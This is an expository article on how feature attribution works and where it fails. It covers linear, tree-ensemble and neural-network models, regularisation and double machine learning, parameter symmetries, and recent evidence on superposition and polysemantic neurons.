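# Explaining how inputs contribute to the predictions of tree ensembles and neural networks

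## Inputs, predictions and contributions

Feature attribution is a family of methods for measuring how much each input of a predictive model contributes to its predictions. An input, or feature, is a measured quantity that the model receives, such as an applicant's income, a car's weight, or the brightness of one pixel. An attribution is the score that a method gives to an input. A refused loan applicant wants attributions to learn what counted against them, a doctor to learn why a model recommends surgery, and a biologist to decide which genes to test next.

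A predictive model is a function f that takes a list of inputs x = (x₁, …, xₚ) and returns a number f(x), such as a price or a probability of default. The general form of the function is fixed, but it contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are chosen during training. A program runs the function on past cases with known outcomes, measures how far off the predictions are, and changes the parameters to reduce the error. Many training procedures also penalise complicated models, which is called regularisation.

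A flexible function can reproduce past cases, including their chance patterns, and still fail on the next applicant, so developers hold some cases back from training to test it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, compared several kinds of model on 3,030 tables of data, training on 80% of each table's rows and measuring the error on the other 20%. A test like this shows whether the predictions are accurate for new cases of the same kind, but not how the function arrives at them. Nothing in training requires any single parameter to have a meaning by itself.

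### Why a linear model seems to explain itself

A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results:

f(x) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Coefficients do not show which input matters most, because their size depends on the units of the inputs. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) predicts a car's horsepower as 2.466 × top speed in miles per hour, minus 13.13 × length in metres, plus 0.063 × engine displacement in cubic centimetres, minus 206.9. Length has by far the largest coefficient because a metre is a large unit. If length were measured in centimetres, its coefficient would be a hundredth as large and every prediction would stay the same.

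Comparing each input with its average removes the problem. If mⱼ is the average of input j over the data, then input j contributes

bⱼ × (xⱼ − mⱼ)

to the prediction, that is, its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The result is in the units of the prediction (horsepower, say), whatever units the input came in. The contributions also add up. The average prediction of a linear model equals its prediction for the average inputs, a + b₁m₁ + … + bₚmₚ, and subtracting this from f(x) leaves exactly the sum of the contributions. Completeness is the name for this property: the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, the reference case with which one compares it.

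In Rousseeuw's model of fuel consumption for 297 cars, the average car weighs 1,562 kilograms and the average prediction is about 0.026 gallons per mile. For a car of 2,000 kilograms, weight adds about 0.005 gallons per mile to the prediction. That figure depends on the baseline, which here is the average car. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices, among them the population average, a case drawn from the training data, and a row of zeros. With a row of zeros, weight would add about 0.02, because the comparison is now with a car that weighs nothing. The arithmetic is just as valid, but it is not much use for explaining why this car burns more fuel than others.

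Contributions can also explain loan decisions. Rousseeuw fitted a logistic regression to 1,000 German loan applications. A logistic regression is a linear model followed by a fixed curve that turns the sum into a probability. The first applicant was a woman in her sixties who wanted a small, short loan to buy a television. Every input except the interest rate contributed favourably, and the model estimated her chance of repaying at above 90%. For a young man who wanted a larger and longer loan, most contributions were unfavourable, and the model estimated a 48% chance.

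This works because one more kilogram, or one more month, adds the same amount to the sum whatever the other inputs are. So there is one natural definition of a contribution for a given linear formula and baseline. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls this definition canonical for linear models and adds that nonlinear functions need a new one.

Even in a linear model, the contributions depend on how the inputs are expressed. In another experiment on the German data, Rousseeuw replaced two inputs, the length of the loan in months and the number of people responsible for repaying it, with their sum and their difference. This left every prediction the same but made the explanation much worse. The two new inputs had a correlation above 0.99, and their contributions became large and opposite, partly cancelling each other and varying more than the total prediction did.

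### Trees, forests, boosting and networks

A decision tree is a sequence of tests. At each branching point, the tree compares one input with a threshold, such as whether income is below 30,000, and sends the case left or right until it reaches a leaf. The prediction is the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf. Training picks the input and threshold at each branching point that reduce the error most. Anyone can explain a prediction from a small tree by reading off the path. But the same input may appear at several branching points, or on only one branch, and it has no coefficient.

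Single trees predict rather poorly. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grew many trees, each on a random sample of the training cases drawn with replacement, and let each split choose only from a small random selection of the inputs. The trees therefore differ, and their errors partly cancel when the forest averages their predictions or, for categories, takes the most common one. On the German credit data, a typical single tree misclassified 33% of the cases left out of its training, while forests of 100 trees misclassified about 24% of test cases. But each prediction of such a forest combines 100 paths instead of following one, which makes it harder to explain. Breiman already called the forest a "black box" and wrote that people would need to understand its mechanism in many applications.

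Gradient boosting also combines trees, but builds them one after another. Friedman (2001) derived the method in *Greedy function approximation*. In its simplest form, each new tree predicts the error left by the earlier trees, and the model adds its output to a running total. Suppose a flat sold for €300,000 and the first tree predicts €260,000. The second tree's target is the missing €40,000. If it predicts €25,000, the total rises to €285,000 and the third tree's target is the remaining €15,000. In practice, the program adds only a fraction of each tree's output, so that no single tree corrects too much. A late tree is hard to interpret alone because it corrects the earlier trees' errors. Forests and boosted trees are both called tree ensembles.

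A neural network starts from linear formulas and bends them. Each unit in a ReLU network (for "rectified linear unit") computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, passes the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. With one layer of K units the whole model is

f(x) = c + v₁ × max(0, s₁) + … + vK × max(0, sK)

where each s is its own weighted sum of all the inputs. Take a unit with s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 4, and a small increase in x₁ raises the output by twice as much. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero, and a small increase in x₁ does nothing. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Trees have interactions too, because a test far down a branch applies only to the cases that reach it.

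Larger networks stack such layers. The plain network in Jiang and colleagues' comparison has two layers of 256 units, with 65,536 weights between those two layers alone. Each input can affect the prediction through all of these weights.

None of these families is clearly the best, so an explanation method that works for only one of them has limited use. On the 1,815 tables where Jiang and colleagues could run every model, the best boosted-tree model won 31.6% of the time and the best conventional neural network won 33.9%. TabPFN, a large network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, won the remaining 34.5%. These results came mostly from default settings, and careful tuning might change them. *TabArena* (2025), a smaller benchmark that did tune its models, found that boosted trees were still strong and that neural networks matched them when given more computing time.

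### One prediction or all of them

A local explanation describes why a model made one prediction, such as why an applicant got a particular score. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a population. The two are closely related in a linear model, since the coefficients are the same for everybody and only the input values differ. For other models, an analyst usually has to build a global explanation from many local ones.

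Averaging an input's contributions over all cases can't summarize its overall importance when contributions are measured from the average. Positive contributions for some people cancel negative ones for others, so bⱼ × (xⱼ − mⱼ) averages to exactly zero for every input. Global summaries therefore use the size of the contributions and ignore their sign. Rousseeuw takes their standard deviation, and a common alternative is the average absolute value. Neither measure shows whether the input raised or lowered the prediction, or for whom.

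The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* illustrates a local explanation with a flat whose predicted price is €300,000, when the average prediction is €310,000. The contributions are €30,000 from a nearby park, €10,000 from the floor area, zero from the second-floor location and −€50,000 from a ban on cats. They sum to −€10,000, as completeness requires. With a linear model, the four contributions would follow from the coefficients. With a forest, the same ban might lower the predicted price of one flat by €50,000 and another by €5,000, depending on their other features, so dividing these joint effects among the inputs requires a choice of method.

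### Three questions about one input

If a method gives income a large score, a reader might take this as a statement about the model, about the data, or about what would happen if people's incomes changed. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the differences exact by defining what it would mean in each case for an input not to matter.

Input j does not matter to the model if some function of the other inputs alone gives the same prediction in every possible case. One can check this by examining f, without any data. Input j does not matter in the data if it is statistically independent of the outcome Y, so that knowing its value gives no information about Y. (A different version of this condition is that input j gives no further information about Y once the other inputs are known.) Input j does not matter under intervention if the outcome would have the same distribution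 whatever value someone set the input to. This is a claim about the world and need not involve the model.

The answers can differ even in simple examples. Raskutti and colleagues describe a model that receives two identical copies of a measurement and returns their average, ½x₁ + ½x₂. The function depends on both copies, but either one is redundant in the data because the other carries the same information. In another of their examples, X changes M, and M changes Y, as when a course improves a skill, which in turn raises pay. Once the skill is known, attendance adds nothing to the prediction of pay, but cancelling the course would still lower pay.

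The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of boxing, which is a good predictor of good eyesight because boxers seldom wear glasses, although boxing lessons will not improve anyone's vision. Prediction methods assume that new cases resemble the old ones, and sending short-sighted people to boxing lessons breaks that assumption. Raskutti and colleagues prove that when an experimenter assigns an input at random, the input has no effect on the outcome if and only if it has no association with it, but the inputs in most training data were not assigned at random.

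An input's effect on a prediction can differ from its effect on the real outcome. In Rousseeuw's example, a young loan applicant's predicted chance of success rises from 48% to 89% if he states that he wants the money for a used car, chooses a shorter loan, and asks his mother to fill in the form so that it lists her age and sex. The prediction depends on those inputs, but calculations on the formula can't establish whether having his mother's name on the form makes the loan more likely to be repaid.

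Which question to answer depends on who needs the explanation. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that a bank explaining a loan refusal should describe the model it used, whereas a biologist looking for genes cares about relationships in the data rather than any one fitted model. That seems right, but the biologist probably also wants to know the effects of interventions, and an explanation that is true to the data is not guaranteed to show them.

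### A loan model that leaves income out

An invented lender makes the difficulty concrete. Its model receives two yes/no inputs: L is 1 for an applicant with low income and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 for an applicant with high debt and 0 otherwise. Half of the applicants have low income, half have high debt, and the two inputs agree in 80% of cases. The model's score for the risk of default is

score = 0.2 + 0.5H

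and L does not appear in it.

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 40% | 0.7 |
| Low income, low debt | 10% | 0.2 |
| Higher income, high debt | 10% | 0.7 |
| Higher income, low debt | 40% | 0.2 |

The average score is 0.45. Among applicants with low income, 80% have high debt, so their average score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Among the others, 20% have high debt, so their average is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3. Applicants with low income therefore score twice as high on average, even though the formula does not include income.

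Changing L for any applicant while keeping H fixed does not change the score. But someone who knows only that an applicant has low income should expect a score of 0.6, not 0.45. The table does not show how a rise in income would affect actual defaults. Better pay might let people clear their debts. Or something else, such as a long illness, might cause both low income and high debt, in which case a modest raise might not reduce the debt.

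An applicant with low income and high debt has a score of 0.7, which is 0.25 above the average. We can defend either zero or a positive number as the low income's contribution to that 0.25.

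## Why regularised coefficients do not measure effects

The loan example came with its coefficients, but a real lender has to estimate them from past loans, usually with some regularisation. Training then looks for the coefficients that minimise

average squared prediction error + λ × penalty

The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, only the fit to the training cases matters, and the method is ordinary least squares. Developers usually try several values of λ and keep the one that gives the best predictions for cases held back from training.

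*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) compares the two best-known penalties for linear models. Ridge penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, b₁² + … + bₚ², and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, |b₁| + … + |bₚ|. Both shrink coefficients towards zero, but the lasso sets many of them to exactly zero, which removes those inputs from the model. Analysts first standardise the inputs to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, because otherwise a length in metres would incur a larger penalty than the same length in centimetres.

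A constraint like this is hard to avoid when there are more inputs than cases, as in genetic studies with thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples. Without one, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. Tibshirani (2012) points out in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* that at least one input has a positive coefficient in some of these sets and a negative one in others.

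### Wrong coefficients that predict well

Take two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.9, and suppose that only the first affects the outcome, so the true coefficients are (1, 0). Given unlimited data, ordinary least squares would find exactly these values. Ridge regression instead gives

b = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Σβ

where β holds the true coefficients, Σ is the matrix of correlations between the inputs, and I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). With λ = 0.1, Σβ is (1, 0.9), the matrix to invert has rows (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), and the result is b = (0.725, 0.225).

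The second input has no effect, yet its coefficient is now almost a quarter of the total. The wrong coefficients make the predictions only slightly worse, adding about 0.015 to the mean squared error, while the first input accounts for a variance of 1 in the outcome. Because the two inputs mostly rise and fall together, the predictions depend mainly on the sum of the coefficients, which has dropped only from 1 to 0.95. Meanwhile, λ times the penalty has fallen from 0.1 to 0.058, because squaring penalises one large coefficient more than two smaller ones with the same sum.

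With limited data, this exchange can improve the predictions. Suppose there are 25 training cases with the same correlation, and each outcome includes random noise with a variance of 1. Without a penalty, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.46, and these random errors add 0.08 to the expected squared error of the predictions. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 roughly halves the standard errors, to 0.24. Random error then adds 0.046 and systematic error adds 0.015, for a total of 0.061. Accepting a little systematic error for a larger reduction in random error is called the bias-variance trade-off. With 1,000 cases, the same λ would make the predictions worse, because random error would add only 0.002 without a penalty. Testing on held-out cases would then lead to a smaller λ.

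In a sample of 25, the ridge coefficients are also nearer to the truth on average, so a penalty can make sense even for someone who wants the coefficients themselves. But they are biased: averaged over many samples, the second coefficient is still 0.225, because ridge regression shifts some of the first coefficient's weight to it. A lender who fitted the earlier loan score by ridge regression would likewise give low income a small positive weight, although the true formula gives it none.

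The coefficient of 0.225 correctly describes the fitted model. If the second input rose by one standard deviation while the first stayed fixed, the prediction would rise by 0.225, but the real outcome would not change.

The lasso does better here. With unlimited data and the same λ, it gives (0.95, 0), so it selects the right input but makes its coefficient slightly too small. When two inputs are identical, however, the lasso has no unique solution. If their coefficients sum to 0.9, then (0.9, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0.2, 0.7) all give the same predictions and the same penalty. Zou and Hastie prove that any split is a solution as long as the signs do not conflict. Ridge regression always splits the total equally because that minimises the sum of squares, so its split contains no more information about which input matters.

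In an example from Tibshirani with five cases and ten inputs, two algorithms minimised the same lasso objective on the same data, but one gave the fourth input a coefficient of 0.497 and the other gave it zero. All lasso solutions for a given dataset and λ make the same predictions and have the same sum of absolute coefficients, and no two give an input opposite signs. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the solution is almost certainly unique. Even then, the solution for one sample can be very different from the solution for the next.

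### The same houses, different variables

In *Machine Learning* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, 2017), Mullainathan and Spiess showed how different the solutions can be. They predicted the logarithm of house values in the 2011 American Housing Survey from 150 variables, such as the numbers of rooms and bathrooms. They trained the models on 10,000 homes and tested them on the other 41,808. Ordinary least squares explained 41.7% of the variation (R²), the lasso 43.3% and a random forest 45.5%.

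The lasso model did not use the number of dining rooms, but this does not show that dining rooms have little to do with a home's value once the other variables are known. Mullainathan and Spiess tested how stable the lasso's choice of variables was by dividing the homes at random into ten parts of about 5,000 and fitting a lasso to each with the same λ. Every run left more than half of the variables unused, but a variable used in one part was often unused in another. Few patterns were stable across all ten parts, although the R² stayed roughly constant.

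This happens because correlated inputs can substitute for each other. A home with more rooms usually has more floor area, so a model can predict about equally well from either, and small chance differences in the sample determine which one it uses. Statisticians call a set of models that fit about equally well a Rashomon set. The same substitution can occur in trees, forests and networks, because they also have regularisers, such as a limit on a tree's depth or on the number of units in a layer.

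In ordinary regression, strong correlation between inputs produces large standard errors, which show that the data cannot separate the inputs' effects. Lasso output has no such indication. Fitting an ordinary regression to the surviving variables does not fix this, because its standard errors assume that every sample would lead to the same variables, and the ten runs show otherwise. Mullainathan and Spiess cite work by Leeb and Pötscher on conditions under which no method can reliably estimate the distribution of the coefficients once the data have been used to select the model.

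Dropping variables also biases the coefficients that remain. Suppose two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.5 and true coefficients of 1 and 0.3. If the regression omits the second input, the first input's coefficient absorbs part of the second's effect and becomes 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15. Economists call this omitted variable bias and usually worry about variables that nobody measured. Mullainathan and Spiess call the lasso's version a "cousin of omitted variable bias", because the penalty removes a variable that is in the dataset.

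Given enough data, the lasso does find the right variables if only a few variables matter and the inputs satisfy the "irrepresentable condition". This condition applies to each input that does not matter. If we regress that input on all the inputs that do matter, and reverse the sign of each coefficient whose input has a negative true effect, the coefficients must add up to a number between −1 and 1.

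In the two-input example the sum is 0.9, so the condition holds. But suppose two uncorrelated inputs each have a true coefficient of 1, and a third has no effect but correlates at 0.6 with both. The sum is now 1.2. A coefficient of 1 on the third input can stand in for coefficients of 0.6 on each of the others, which add up to 1.2, so using the third input reduces the penalty. With λ = 0.1 and unlimited data, the lasso gives about (0.93, 0.93, 0.04). The third coefficient is small but not zero, and more data will not remove it. No one can check the condition directly, because that requires knowing which inputs matter. Mullainathan and Spiess doubt that it is realistic for house prices, and their doubt seems justified because the 150 inputs describing a home overlap.

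### When the penalty falls on the controls

Often an analyst cares about only one coefficient, such as the effect of a policy, and includes other inputs, the controls, only to make the comparison fair. Penalising the controls' coefficients but not the policy's can make the error worse.

In the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, suppose the first is the control and the second, which has no effect, is the policy. When ridge regression penalised both coefficients, the policy's was 0.225. If only the control's coefficient is penalised, still with λ = 0.1, it falls from 1 to 0.655 and the policy's rises to 0.31. The penalty prevents the model from adjusting fully for the control, and the policy's unpenalised coefficient makes up most of the difference.

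DiTraglia and Liu (2024), in *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, derive the general formula for this bias, which goes by the name of regularisation-induced confounding. With one standardised control it reduces to

bias = ρ × λ / (1 − ρ² + λ) × β

where ρ is the correlation between policy and control and β is the control's true effect. The bias disappears if the control is unrelated to the policy or has no effect on the outcome, but in either case there would have been no confounding to adjust for. A λ that is good for predicting the outcome can still be bad for estimating the effect, because held-out prediction error barely registers the problem. In this example the bias of 0.31 adds only about 0.02 to the mean squared error.

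### Double machine learning

Double machine learning uses flexible models to adjust for the controls while limiting the damage from their errors. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, start from the model

Y = θD + g(X) + noise

where D is the treatment (the policy or other input of interest), X stands for the controls, g is an unknown function that may be complicated, and θ is the effect to estimate. The method goes as follows.

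1. Train one model to predict the outcome Y from the controls alone, and another to predict the treatment D from the controls alone.
2. Subtract the predictions from the actual values. What remains of D is the part of the treatment that the controls do not predict, and likewise for Y.
3. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimate of θ.

If both models are linear and have no penalty, the slope is exactly the coefficient on D in an ordinary regression. The benefit appears when the models are imperfect. In the example, ridge regression with λ = 0.1 shrinks each prediction by about 9%. The outcome residual therefore still contains 0.091 times the control and the treatment residual contains 0.082 times it. These remnants affect the slope only through their product:

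0.091 × 0.082 / (0.19 + 0.082²) ≈ 0.038

where 0.19 is the variance of the part of the policy that the control does not predict. The bias is 0.038 instead of 0.31. If λ is halved, the bias of the one-model approach falls to 0.19 and that of double machine learning to 0.011.

This corrects what Ahrens and colleagues call regularisation bias. Overfitting causes a separate bias. A flexible model trained on a case partly reproduces the chance error in that case's outcome, so its residuals no longer accurately measure what the controls leave unexplained. The remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the sample, commonly into five or ten parts. The analyst trains the models on all parts but one, computes residuals for the part left out, and repeats this until every case has a residual from models that were not trained on it.

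Ahrens and colleagues tested both corrections in a simulation based on 9,915 American households, where the treatment was eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan and the outcome was net financial assets. The true average effect was about $6,889. Because the effect may vary between households, they used a formula for the average effect that combines an outcome model and a treatment model differently but is also insensitive to small errors in either. All versions used random forests with the same settings.

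| Method | Average bias | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, with cross-fitting | $47 | 94.5% |
| Both models, without cross-fitting | $142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome model only, with cross-fitting | $595 | 83.4% |
| Treatment model only, with cross-fitting | $756 | 85.1% |

Most of the improvement here came from using two models. Cross-fitting mattered more in another of their simulations, which had 200 instruments (variables that affect the outcome only by influencing the treatment). Without cross-fitting, none of the 95% intervals from 1,000 runs contained the true value.

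### What the estimate assumes

The first assumption is that the controls capture everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, so that among people with the same controls the treatment is as good as random. Better prediction cannot make up for a confounder missing from the data. The second assumption is overlap, which means that people with any given controls have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026) lists a third condition, consistency, which means that the outcome observed for a treated person is the one that treatment would produce.

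*Machine Labor* (Angrist and Frandsen, 2019) illustrates what defending the first assumption involves. Graduates of private American colleges earned about 21 log points (roughly 23%) more than graduates of public ones. Controlling for ability and family background reduced the gap to 14 log points. Dale and Krueger had earlier compared people who applied to and got into similarly selective colleges, reasoning that applications reflect ambition and admissions reflect ability. The advantage disappeared in that comparison.

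Angrist and Frandsen used one lasso to select controls that predict earnings and another to select controls that predict attending a private college, then included all the selected controls in an ordinary regression. As they varied the settings, the number and identity of the selected controls changed, but the estimated return to private college stayed close to zero. So the instability in the housing experiment need not ruin an estimate of one effect, because any of several interchangeable controls can make the same adjustment. But the argument about applications came from economists, and the lasso only helped to choose among ways of implementing it.

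Double machine learning also needs accurate models. A common benchmark is that their errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases, so that 16 times as much data more than halves them. This is less demanding than the usual rate for an average, whose error halves with four times the data. But Ahrens and colleagues note that no known method achieves it for a completely unrestricted function of many inputs, and that many of the theoretical guarantees do not cover standard software with default settings.

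They used 258,352 tasks from Amazon's MTurk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to test whether better-paid tasks fill faster. They adjusted for the tasks' descriptions and other features with 12 different learning methods, and the estimates ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. The two extremes came from neural networks that explained under 2% of the variation in how long tasks took to fill, and both had standard errors above 3. Three boosted-tree models explained about 86% and gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06, meaning that 10% more pay shortens the wait by about half a percent. Accuracy on held-out cases can therefore help rule out bad models, but it cannot show that the controls are sufficient.

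Newer predictors may ease the accuracy problem. Weckstein and colleagues tested TabPFN, the pretrained network from the earlier benchmark, in simulations where the identifying assumptions held by design. With 5,000 cases and controls related to treatment and outcome in complicated ways, its bias was under 2% of the true effect, compared with 8–10% for three ensembles of conventional methods. But with 200 cases and no cross-fitting, only 66% of its 95% intervals contained the true effect even in a simple setting, apparently because the network had memorised who received the treatment.

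Small samples cause other problems. DiTraglia and Liu object that double machine learning treats the first-stage predictions as if they were known exactly. Their Bayesian version accounts for the uncertainty in those predictions, and it gave smaller errors and more reliable intervals in simulations. Kwon and Steiner (2026), in *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference*, found that refitting both models with all the controls that either lasso selected helps, and that conventional estimation sometimes did as well as machine learning or better. With a modest number of well-understood controls, an ordinary regression may be enough.

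Even when the procedure works, it estimates only the one effect the analyst chose in advance, and the coefficients on the controls still do not measure effects. Repeating it for each of 150 inputs would not fix this, because each input needs its own argument about what else to hold fixed. In the earlier example of the course and pay, skill is a poor control for estimating the effect of the course, since adjusting for it removes the benefit being estimated. But someone estimating the effect of skill might well need to control for the course.

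## How interactions and shared weights hide an input's effect

With unlimited data and no penalty, the linear models in the earlier examples would recover their true coefficients, but nonlinear models would still be hard to interpret. Even if a lender's neural network computed every applicant's true risk exactly, nobody could determine the effect of income by looking at its weights.

Interactions can hide an input's effect partly because the effect may vary with the other inputs. In the function f(x) = x₁ × x₂, for example, raising x₁ by one changes the prediction by x₂, so the effect is 3 when x₂ is 3, 0 when x₂ is 0, and −3 when x₂ is −3. If x₂ is 3 half the time and −3 the other half, the average effect of x₁ is zero, even though x₁ affects every prediction.

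Dividing the prediction between the inputs is no easier. Suppose x₁ rises from 0 to 2 and x₂ rises from 0 to 3, which raises the prediction from 0 to 6. If the inputs change one at a time, the prediction stays at 0 until the second change, so the whole 6 seems to come from whichever input changes last. Completeness requires the two contributions to sum to 6, but it does not determine the split.

Analysts can also put an interaction into a regression explicitly, as b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂. But b₁ is then the effect of x₁ only when x₂ is zero, so it depends on where the scale of x₂ starts. For example, the model x₁x₂ has a coefficient of 0 on x₁. Rewriting it with z = x₂ − 5 gives 5x₁ + x₁z, which makes the same predictions but has a coefficient of 5 on x₁.

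### Different weights, same predictions

A network with one input and one ReLU unit computes v × max(0, wx). With w = 2 and v = 3, it returns 6x for any positive x and zero otherwise. With w = 200 and v = 0.03, it returns the same outputs, so the input has the same effect even though w is a hundred times larger.

The same trick works on any ReLU unit in a larger network. Multiplying all its incoming weights and its constant by a positive number α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, leaves the predictions unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes, called parameter symmetries. Another is reordering the units in a layer, with each unit keeping its weights and constant. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scaling factor for every hidden unit and d! orderings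 for a layer of d units. For a layer of 256 units, like those in the benchmark network described earlier, d! has 507 digits.

Rescaling a unit's weights generally changes the network's function if the unit uses a smooth curve such as tanh instead of ReLU. However, because tanh(−s) = −tanh(s), flipping the signs of all the unit's incoming weights, including its bias, and all its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. The sign of a single weight therefore doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction.

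We could remove some of this freedom by convention, for example by rescaling every unit so that its incoming weights have a standard size and then sorting the units. A penalty on squared weights also removes some of it. Among all positive pairs with a product of 6, the penalty favours w = v ≈ 2.45. But that value comes from the penalty and is no better a measure of the input's effect than 2 or 200.

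Nor would such a convention always leave only one set of weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that some regions of the parameter space have no symmetries beyond rescaling and reordering, but other networks do have them. For example, max(0, s) − max(0, −s) equals s for every s, so a network can compute x₁ + x₂ with four units:

max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂)

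or with two:

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

Each unit in the first network receives one input, while each unit in the second receives both. Inputs are entangled when they share the same parameters, as in the second network, so that no parameter belongs to just one input. Entanglement is different from interaction, since the second network entangles its inputs completely even though x₁ + x₂ has no interaction.

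### One input, many routes

Ordinary training does nothing to keep the effects of different inputs separate. In the benchmark network with two layers of 256 units, each input can affect the prediction through 65,536 paths, and all inputs share the weights after the first layer. Which paths carry a signal depends on the case, because a ReLU unit outputs zero when its sum is negative.

Two units are enough to see the consequences:

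f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both units are on and the output is 4 − 2 = 2. A small increase in x₁ raises both terms equally, so the output does not change. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the second unit is off and the output is 4, so a small increase in x₁ raises the output by the same amount. The two weights on x₁ are both 1 in each case. The slope at a particular point, called the gradient, differs between the two cases, but it describes the function near that point, not any single weight.

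Tree ensembles spread an input's effect over splits instead of weights. A forest of 500 trees with 100 splits each has 50,000 splits, or an average of 2,500 for each of 20 inputs. A split on income far down a branch might apply only to applicants over 40 with high debt and no mortgage.

Different trees can also compute the same function. Suppose the invented lender's score is 0.7 for applicants with both low income and high debt and 0.2 for everybody else. One tree splits on debt first, then splits the high-debt applicants by income. Another splits on income first, then splits the low-income applicants by debt. Both trees compute the score exactly. As before, 40% of applicants have both low income and high debt, 10% have only low income and 10% have only high debt. The first split in either tree therefore removes two thirds of the squared error, and the second removes the rest. A measure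 that credits each input with the error its splits remove would rate debt twice as high as income in the first tree and half as high in the second.

Counting the splits on an input does not measure the size of its effect. If a boosted model adds €20,000 to the predicted price of every flat above 80 square metres, it may do so in one tree or in twenty trees that add €1,000 each.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

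Individual weights may be unreadable, but a hidden unit, or neuron, could still detect something recognisable, such as a dog's snout or a passage in French. The activation function gives some reason to expect this. Without one, we could mix a layer's units together in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the next layer, so single units would have no particular meaning. ReLU rules out most such mixing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons, but does not guarantee it.

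Researchers often found that individual neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions (in a layer of neurons, each neuron is one dimension).

Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in small networks trained on artificial data. One network compressed five concepts into two dimensions and then recovered them with ReLU units. When the concepts were often present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

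The angles between the arrows explain why superposition needs concepts to be rare. If every arrow has length 1 and only one concept is present, the reading is 1 along that concept's arrow, 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows, and −0.81 along the other two. If each ReLU unit first subtracts 0.31, only the concept that is present keeps a positive value, 0.69. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are present together, the readings along their arrows fall to 0.19, while the absent concept between them reads 0.62. After the subtraction, the network recovers only the absent concept. Superposition therefore works when such coincidences are rare enough that the errors they cause add less to the loss than leaving concepts out would.

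If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, the concepts cannot each have their own neuron, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) concludes that this forces neurons to be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that concepts stored at right angles also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions do not line up with individual neurons, and that polysemantic neurons appear even in networks with more capacity than they need. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in trained models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

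Many researchers nevertheless stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders instead. These are separate networks that represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set. The researchers hoped that each direction would stand for one concept.

### The 2026 evidence on neurons

The case for going back to neurons grew during 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the directions from sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples, including some that Cammarata had helped to find.

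Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and attributes much apparent polysemanticity to gradual growth in what a neuron detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

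The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. Earlier work also gives reason for caution about such labels. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the inputs that most strongly activated trained neurons and random directions in the network. They found coherent patterns about equally often in both. A convincing label for a neuron's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence unless somebody also tests what the neuron does.

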